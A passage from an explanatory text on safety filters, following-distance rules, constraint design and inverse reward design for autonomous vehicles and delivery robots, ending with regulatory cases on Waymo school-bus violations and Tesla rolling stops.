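To avoid this, a filter has to look further ahead. A *predictive controller* uses a model of the vehicle's motion to plan the next few seconds, carries out only the first step of that plan, and then plans again from new measurements. It can act as a filter if every plan ends in a state that is safe to stay in, such as standing still. A simple version works as follows:

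1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts where the vehicle would be after that action, and checks whether it could then brake to a stop without hitting anything.
3. If so, the vehicle carries out the action, and the filter stores the braking plan.
4. If not, the vehicle follows the braking plan from the previous step.

As long as the vehicle starts with a safe plan and the predictions are correct, it always has a safe plan to fall back on.

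This version can be jerky because it switches straight from the proposed action to braking. Xu and colleagues combined the fallback plan with a barrier function, h, which is the smallest clearance the cars would have if they all braked to a stop along their routes. The filter looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps this clearance from shrinking too fast. It used the braking plan 3.3 times per 1,000 decisions, compared with 65.7 for the simple version.

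Looking ahead without a guaranteed fallback is less reliable. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) added a filter to a learned steering policy. The filter simulates a few steps of each possible action and picks the nearest acceptable one. When the car started up to 4.2 metres from its path, the filter intervened often, but the car still sometimes left its permitted corridor.

### A safe following distance

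A filter also needs a definition of "safe". For cars, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives one widely discussed definition. Its model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. The aim is that the car never causes an accident. It may still be in one, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

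The rear car's distance is safe if it can avoid a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car speeds up throughout its response time before braking. The smallest safe distance is

v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or more, and the front car brakes at b_f at most.

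Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 16 metres and reaches 17 m/s. It needs another 36.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops within 14.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 16 + 36.1 − 14.1, or about 38 metres. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
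|---|---|
| As above | 38 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 26 m |
| Response time of 2 s | 65 m |
| Rear car does not speed up while responding | 29 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 2 m/s² | 74 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 41 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 52 m |
| Both cars drive at 30 m/s | 103 m |

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. Once the distance becomes too short, the car must make a *proper response*. After the response time, it brakes at b_r or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the distance is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the car in front keeps to the assumptions and does not reverse.

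If the assumptions are wrong, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the rear car follows 38 metres behind the front car, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 4.7 m/s. If instead the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the front car at 8.5 m/s.

Designers could guard against this by assuming that other cars brake extremely hard, but then they would have to treat every car in front as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that incompatible with normal traffic and want regulators to set the assumed values.

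### Learned policies with and without a filter

Xu and colleagues tested their filters on ten policies that drove fast and collided often. Each policy drove all 12 to 16 cars on a simulated intersection or roundabout. The table gives the collisions per kilometre and the number of cars per second that reached their destination.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 |
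| Barrier function for the next step only, best version | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Simple switch to a braking plan | 0 | 1.18 |
| Barrier function along a braking plan | 0 | 1.20 |

More cars arrived when they used a filter, mainly because the simulator removed cars that collided and started them on new trips. The figures therefore don't show whether the filter delayed cars that would have arrived anyway.

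The researchers do compare travel times with those of people, using recordings of 1,264 human drivers on a German roundabout. When they replaced every driver with a filtered policy, none of the cars collided, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. About 90% of the time saved came before the cars merged into the roundabout. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies had the same chance at 1.4 seconds. In one scene, the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let the entering car in.

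The filter permits such an entry because it checks for collisions but not for right of way, whereas RSS includes the rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken". Part of the time saved may therefore come from manoeuvres that many people would consider inconsiderate or illegal. The simulated cars also had an advantage over the people, since each car had access to the positions and routes of all the others.

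*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe-distance rule to check actions such as speeding up or changing lanes. On a simulated two-lane highway, a standard learned policy collided in 91.4% of episodes, a policy with a Lagrange multiplier collided in 3.1%, and a policy whose actions had to pass the check never collided.

The check was much less effective when nearby cars sometimes forced their way into the next lane, because the filter applied a correct distance formula to the wrong cars. Collisions then occurred in 62.0% of episodes, almost the same as the 62.1% for the policy with a multiplier. The researchers added a module that, among other changes, counts a car near the lane line as being in both lanes. This reduced the rate to 12.5%, and their full system reduced it to 7.1%. In normal traffic on a wider road, the full system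 averaged 7.3 m/s without a collision, while most other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s, so its safety there did not come from driving slowly.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested a controller that had learned to cross intersections quickly while avoiding collisions. In tests with three vehicles, it collided in 4 of 100 cases, rising to 12 with four vehicles and 15 with five. With a filter it never collided, but the filter also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely.

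A predictive controller can also work with a policy instead of correcting it. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, first presented in 2023, in which a policy drafts a path and the controller improves it. The policy was trained beforehand with a Lagrange multiplier that varied with the situation. In the table, a failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and the target speed was 25 m/s.

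| Traffic | System | Failed episodes | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Policy alone | 30.8% | 23.1 m/s |
| Light | Controller alone | 62.5% | 24.4 m/s |
| Light | Both | 21.5% | 24.6 m/s |
| Dense | Policy alone | 54.0% | 22.5 m/s |
| Dense | Controller alone | 78.8% | 24.8 m/s |
| Dense | Both | 35.3% | 24.5 m/s |

The policy and controller together were safer than either alone, and faster than the policy alone. But they still failed in more than a fifth of episodes in light traffic. One likely reason is that the controller may relax its collision limits when it cannot find a plan that meets them, so it has no guaranteed fallback.

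### When no action is permitted

A filter designed for the worst possible behaviour from everyone nearby may keep a robot from moving at all. Suppose the delivery robot needs half a second to react, and its filter must allow for any pedestrian rushing towards it at 2 m/s. The robot then may not move, even at a crawl, while anyone is within a metre, which is nearly always the case on a crowded pavement.

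Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. When a planner predicts each person's path separately, its predictions become less certain further into the future, until the places where people might be cover every way forward. Better individual predictions do not solve this, because a dense crowd may leave no free path unless people make room. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, including how each gives way to the others. However, the robot then relies on people's cooperation, and a pedestrian looking at a phone may not step aside.

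Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take a similar position on lane changes. In most societies, a car would block traffic if it waited for a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust, so their model allows lane changes that rely on others to respond reasonably. A more exact filter also helps. When Xu and colleagues replaced each car's true shape with a slightly larger rounded one, their filter fell back on braking twice as often.

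Gadipudi and colleagues had three simulated robots cross an area with four obstacles. Robots that saw the whole area cut through narrow gaps and collided in 7% to 8% of episodes. Robots that saw only their surroundings waited instead and never collided, though their rate of reaching goals was 4 to 6 percentage points lower. Waiting is a good fallback for a slow robot on a pavement, but it should not stop in the middle of a road.

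### Policies that depend on their filter

A filter can also keep an agent safe during training, unlike the constrained training methods. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no safety violations during training on two tasks, and final performance at least as good as without a filter. However, the filter must not be too restrictive, because an agent cannot learn a good manoeuvre that the filter always blocks.

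But an agent that trains with a safety filter may never learn to be safe without it. Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots with a standard algorithm and a filter. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. During training, the filter had replaced many dangerous proposed actions with the same safe one, so the algorithm learned that the dangerous proposals led to good results. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no experience of getting out of one.

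One remedy is to leave the filter on after training, which Alshiekh and colleagues concluded was necessary for their shield. A policy that relies on constant correction is still undesirable, because it has no protection if the filter fails.

Designers can also subtract points whenever the filter changes an action. Xu and colleagues did this while training their ten unsafe policies further with the filter on. Afterwards, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre without the filter, down from 0.89. With the filter on, it changed 6.1% of actions, down from 13.7%. Gadipudi and colleagues had less success with a similar penalty. In one group of tests, several robots trained with it still collided in 23% to 67% of episodes once the filter was removed. The two studies used different tasks and learning algorithms, so it is unclear when the penalty is enough.

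Gadipudi and colleagues propose training the policy to imitate the filter. They generate artificial situations in which robots are about to collide, record the filter's response to each, and use these responses as training examples. The policy also learns only from actions that the robots carried out, not from the proposals that the filter replaced. Without a filter, the trained robots had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when they sensed only their surroundings. This is strong evidence but not a guarantee, because a true rate of 1.7 collisions per 1,000 episodes would still produce no collisions in 1,800 episodes about 5% of the time. In groups of twenty, after training in groups of three, the robots collided in 3.3% of episodes with random starts and goals.

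One reason to want robots that don't need a filter is the computing time a filter takes. A central filter for twenty robots took 16.9 of every 50 milliseconds, not counting the time to collect their data. This argument is weaker if each vehicle can run its own filter. With 50 cars, the version by Xu and colleagues took an average of 8 of the 100 milliseconds available.

### What the guarantees assume

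Proofs that a filter prevents collisions depend on correct sensing, a correct model of motion, and limits on what others will do.

In experiments, the safety filter often gets accurate position data. Yan and colleagues read the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, and Gadipudi and colleagues tracked their real drones with a motion-capture system. On a street, a filter that relies on cameras cannot brake for a pedestrian they miss.

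The model of motion has to cover the vehicle's brakes and tyres as well as the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe following distance is very different on an icy hill than on dry, flat pavement. A car that always kept the distance needed in the worst conditions would be so slow that few people would want to use it. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many narrow ranges and proving safety for each. The car could then follow more closely on a dry road, but it would have to recognise which range it was in. The proof by Xu and colleagues covers only the moments when the filter checks the cars, ten times a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres between checks.

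The third assumption is the hardest to verify, because other people do not have to behave as it assumes. Xu and colleagues assume that every vehicle runs the filter and shares its position and route without delay, and they left pedestrians and cyclists out of their tests. Alshiekh and colleagues make the condition explicit in their game, where the agent counts as having won if the surroundings do something the model rules out, and the shield then no longer guarantees anything. A filter therefore protects only against the dangers its designers included.

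## What can a safety rule miss?

A safety rule covers only the harms that its designers thought of and the agent can measure, and it permits any harm below the limit. Designers who set safety as a constraint must therefore still specify what they want, but in the safety cost instead of the reward. Knox and colleagues note that their checks for reward functions apply equally to cost functions.

### A hazard that nobody listed

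Suppose a new cycle path gives the delivery robot a fourth route, which takes 350 seconds. The robot never hits anyone there, but it is wide and slow, so cyclists swerve into the road to get past. On 12 of every 1,000 trips, a cyclist falls or is hit by a car. The safety cost counts only the robot's own collisions, so the cycle path has a safety cost of zero.

Without a constraint, the robot takes the fast route and has 10 collisions per 1,000 trips. Under a limit of 0 collisions, it used to take the slow route, but it now takes the cycle path, which also meets the limit and is 70 seconds faster. The constraint therefore replaces 10 collisions with 12 uncounted injuries. A collision penalty above 5,000 has the same effect. Both the limit and the penalty discourage only the harm that the designers count, which makes the robot more likely to choose a route that causes other harm.

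A longer list of harms would help, but it is hard to know when the list is complete. Knox and colleagues mention progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the vehicle. Those affected include cyclists, nearby residents and the governments that maintain the roads, and their interests differ from place to place. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring whether a reward matches those interests.

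### A hazard that the sensors miss

Even a harm on the list has no effect on the agent's choices if the agent fails to detect it. Suppose the delivery robot counts collisions with a bumper sensor that detects only 40% of them. The fast route causes 10 collisions per 1,000 trips, but the robot counts only 4, which is within a limit of 5. The robot therefore takes that route on every trip, and appears in the company's records to have met the limit.

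If the robot can influence what the sensor misses, training may make the problem worse. Suppose the bumper does not react to glancing contact. A policy that brushes past people then saves time without a recorded collision, so training favours it over a policy that waits. The simulated cars in Tartu exploited a similar gap when they swung around the red-light line. The NAVSIM score also had a gap, because it gave no weight to direction.

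Sensors can also fail without the vehicle detecting the failure. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating this possibility in Tesla cars that use Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a component that allegedly fails both to detect when poor visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to a further stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. If such a fault exists, a limit on risk at every moment may give little protection, because a car that calculates its risk from degraded images can underestimate it.

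### Risk within the limit

Suppose engineers fit the delivery robot with better brakes, which halve the collision rate on every route. The fast route now causes 5 collisions per 1,000 trips. Under an average limit of 5, the robot used to take that route on half of its trips, but now it can take it every time. Its average travel time falls from 360 to 300 seconds, but its collision rate stays at 5 per 1,000 trips, so the better brakes only make it faster.

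A fixed penalty can do worse than the limit, because better brakes can lead to more collisions. With the old brakes and a penalty of 13,000, the robot took the slow route and had no collisions. The new brakes double the break-even penalty to 24,000, so the robot switches to the fast route and has 5 collisions per 1,000 trips. The limit prevents collisions from rising, but to make the street safer, the designers have to lower it whenever the equipment improves or add a penalty for collisions within it.

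Agents can use up a margin in space or time in the same way. The filtered cars that entered a roundabout 1.4 seconds ahead of other traffic followed their safety rule, even though other cars had to brake for them.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers who cannot list every hazard can build a robot that treats their list as incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains how, using the example of an engineer called Alice who builds a robot that she expects to travel over lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching its target quickly and for avoiding grass where possible. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that follows her reward literally drives into it.

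Their alternative is to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The robot reasons in four steps:

1. It considers many possible intended rewards, each with its own weights for grass, dirt, lava and so on.
2. It assumes that Alice chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the places she had in mind.
3. It works out how probable each intended reward is, given the reward she wrote and the places in which she expected the robot to work.
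4. It picks a route that does well even under the worst of the plausible intentions.

The second step has a precise form. If the true weights are w*, the probability that Alice writes the weights w is proportional to

exp(β × expected true return in the training environment),

where the robot's behaviour in that environment comes from optimising w, and the true return uses w*. The number β expresses how good a designer Alice is. If β is 0, she picks a reward at random, and what she wrote reveals nothing. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then turns this into a probability for each possible w*.

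The robot can put some trust in the weight Alice chose for grass, because the training environment had grass and a badly wrong weight would have led to bad routes there. But the environment had no lava, so the routes would have been exactly the same whether the reward penalised lava or ignored it. The written reward is therefore no evidence of which she meant.

Suppose the delivery robot learned on streets without trams and now meets a tram line. Crossing it takes 60 seconds, and going around takes 100. The robot considers three equally likely penalties that its designers might have intended for crossing.

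| Intended penalty | Return for crossing | Return for going around |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | −100 |
| 20 | −80 | −100 |
| 70 | −130 | −100 |
| Average | −90 | −100 |
| Worst case | −130 | −100 |

A robot that maximises the average return crosses the line, while one that plans for the worst case goes around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with one average reward.

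Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards. The table assumes that ordinary pavement has the same value under every intention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. When they used the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tended to stay there. The typical terrain of the training environment worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps still had routes much like the old ones.

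"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the more realistic tests, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

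Another test gave the robot two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava. One classified it as grass and the other as the target. The written reward used one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. This caution protects against some sensor faults, but not when both sensors make the same mistake.

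The method makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, whether it is dangerous or useful, so a delivery robot might refuse to use a new footbridge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers about such cases. The method also requires a great deal of planning, and it works only if one of the candidate rewards is close to the intended one. They tested it on simple maps with weighted-sum rewards, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on busy streets.

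Inverse reward design's central assumption, as stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that the designer knows the true reward implicitly and approximately optimises it in training. This assumption can also fail. Suppose the delivery robot's training streets already had a cycle path, and its designers did not notice the cyclists swerving. The robot would take the missing penalty as evidence that the designers did not mind the swerving. Inverse reward design may therefore be misled by hazards that were present in training but overlooked, although it can help with hazards that were absent.

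### Learning limits from what people do

Designers can also look for missing rules in the behaviour of people who already do the job. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations, and related methods infer constraints. Suppose engineers have recordings of couriers on foot and assume that the couriers want to save time. One simple method works as follows:

1. Calculate which routes couriers would take if they cared only about time.
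2. Compare these routes with the recordings.
3. Find the place that the predicted couriers use most and the real ones avoid, and mark it as forbidden.
4. Recalculate the routes, and repeat until the predictions match the recordings.

Suppose the quickest route crosses a courtyard, and a courier with no reason to avoid it would cross it 60% of the time. If 20 couriers all walk around it, a rule against crossing is a much better explanation than chance, because the probability of all 20 avoiding it by chance is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million.

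But the recordings do not show the reason for the rule. The courtyard might be a school playground, or its gate might have been locked that week, in which case the robot would keep making a pointless detour. The method also cannot find a rule about something that never appears in the recordings, so the robot learns nothing about trams if the couriers never came across a tram line.

A more serious problem is that people break rules. If one of the 20 couriers crosses the courtyard, a strict learner has to infer that crossing is allowed. A tolerant learner can treat that crossing as a mistake, but its designers have to decide how many violations to tolerate. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at walking pace. No reasonable tolerance will recover the rule that cars must stop, and the learner will infer that they only need to slow down. Likewise, if most recorded drivers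 exceed the speed limit, the learned limit will be higher than the posted one.

This can affect driving systems even if nobody tries to learn constraints, because many planners begin by imitating human drivers. Such a system might copy what drivers did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, when a school bus had stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law required drivers to stop, but six vehicles drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five were ordinary passenger vehicles, and the sixth was a driverless Waymo taxi.

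Engineers need a written rule to remove illegal driving from the recorded demonstrations, and they could give the car that rule directly. Demonstrations are therefore more useful for teaching customs that no law spells out, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian, than for teaching rules about stop signs and school buses.

### Waymo and the school buses

The Austin incident was one of many. NHTSA opened its first evaluation in October 2025 after media reports about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's request for information, the car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus.

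Waymo gave a cause for many such incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA that December. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In September 2025, Waymo widely deployed software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend. The driving system could then wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the road. Waymo said it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

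Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer puts moving out of a school bus's way above staying stopped for it. In effect, Waymo gave priority to the rule that protects children.

The incidents continued after Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that it had updated its software. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after that date. In one of the five, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved the old software, because the update took until 17 November to reach every car. But the count had risen to 23 by late January, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

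On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, adds that NHTSA wants to determine what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after 17 November 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total number confidential. It also quotes Waymo's response that the company has made "significant improvements" around school buses and received no citations since March.

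Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The Austin letter covers about 13 weeks of school before the remedy was complete. Up to about 40 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query. At a constant weekly rate, about three quarters of the incidents would have come after the remedy. If only slightly more than half did, the weekly rate fell by about two thirds. The real change could be larger or smaller, depending on when NHTSA stopped counting, how many cars were on the road and how carefully schools reported incidents.

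Waymo's answer is also open to doubt, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a ticket, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. Still, a long period without citations would be encouraging if the schools kept watching as closely as before.

In December 2025, Waymo instead used human drivers as its benchmark. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. On the Austin street where five human drivers passed one bus, a car could meet that standard and still break the law regularly.

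Waymo cars have broken other well-known traffic rules besides those for school buses. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Tesla's rolling stops and school zones

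In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their Full Self-Driving software had a feature that let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The feature worked only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla removed it with a software update and told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes caused by the feature. The engineers had set explicit conditions for breaking the rule that cars must stop fully, so the car behaved as they intended.

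Other cases are less clear. NHTSA opened an evaluation of about 2.9 million Tesla vehicles over violations that include driving through red lights (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). In October 2026 the agency began to examine a petition over alleged speeding by Tesla's driverless taxis in active school zones. The petitioner submitted videos of several incidents, and the probe covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), a Bloomberg report. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

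### A designed choice, a learned habit or a perception error

The makers of all these cars knew the traffic rules, so they had not forgotten to list the hazard. The public record does not establish that the companies traded safety for travel time. A car can break a known rule because its designers permitted it, because it learned the behaviour from data or a reward, or because it misjudged the situation.

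| Case | What the car did | Cause reported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, before the 2022 recall | Rolled through all-way stops | Deliberate feature |
| Waymo, September to November 2025 | Drove on after slowing or stopping for a school bus | Wrong prediction, combined with a feature for clearing the way |
| Waymo, 12 January 2026 | Stopped for a school bus, then passed it | Wrong answer from a remote worker |
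| Waymo, other incidents after the remedy | Passed stopped school buses | Not established |
| Tesla, 2026 petition | Allegedly sped in school zones | Not established |

Tesla's rolling stop probably saved a few seconds at each junction, but people decided to permit it, so it is not evidence that a policy discovered an unsafe shortcut by itself.

The Waymo recall involves both a misjudgement and a designed feature, which was meant to save time for the bus. The recall report does not mention a reward or the taxi's own travel time.

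On 12 January, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB, it then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker mistakenly answered "No", so the car drove on with the stop arms still extended. The investigation is still open, and this incident does not explain the others.

None of these cases has been shown to be a learned habit. A Tesla taxi that speeds in a school zone could have learned to do so by imitating human drivers, who also speed there, or it could have misread a sign. In September 2026, Claims Journal carried a report that a Belgian safety group had found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. Videos of a speeding car don't show which explanation is right.

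Investigators with access to the software could tell the causes apart. They could look in the code for a setting that permits the behaviour, like the one in Tesla's code. They could also replay an incident with corrected information, for example by marking the bus's lights as flashing. If the car then waits, the cause was a perception error. If it still drives on and no setting explains it, they could check how often human drivers do the same in the training data. They could also use Knox and colleagues' test to check whether the reward favoured the illegal trip over waiting.

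Whether a stricter rule would help also depends on the cause. Waymo's remedy introduced a requirement to stay stopped for a school bus, which overrides a feature that prompts the car to move. That requirement would not have kept the car stopped on 12 January, because the car had just received the answer that the bus's signals were not active.
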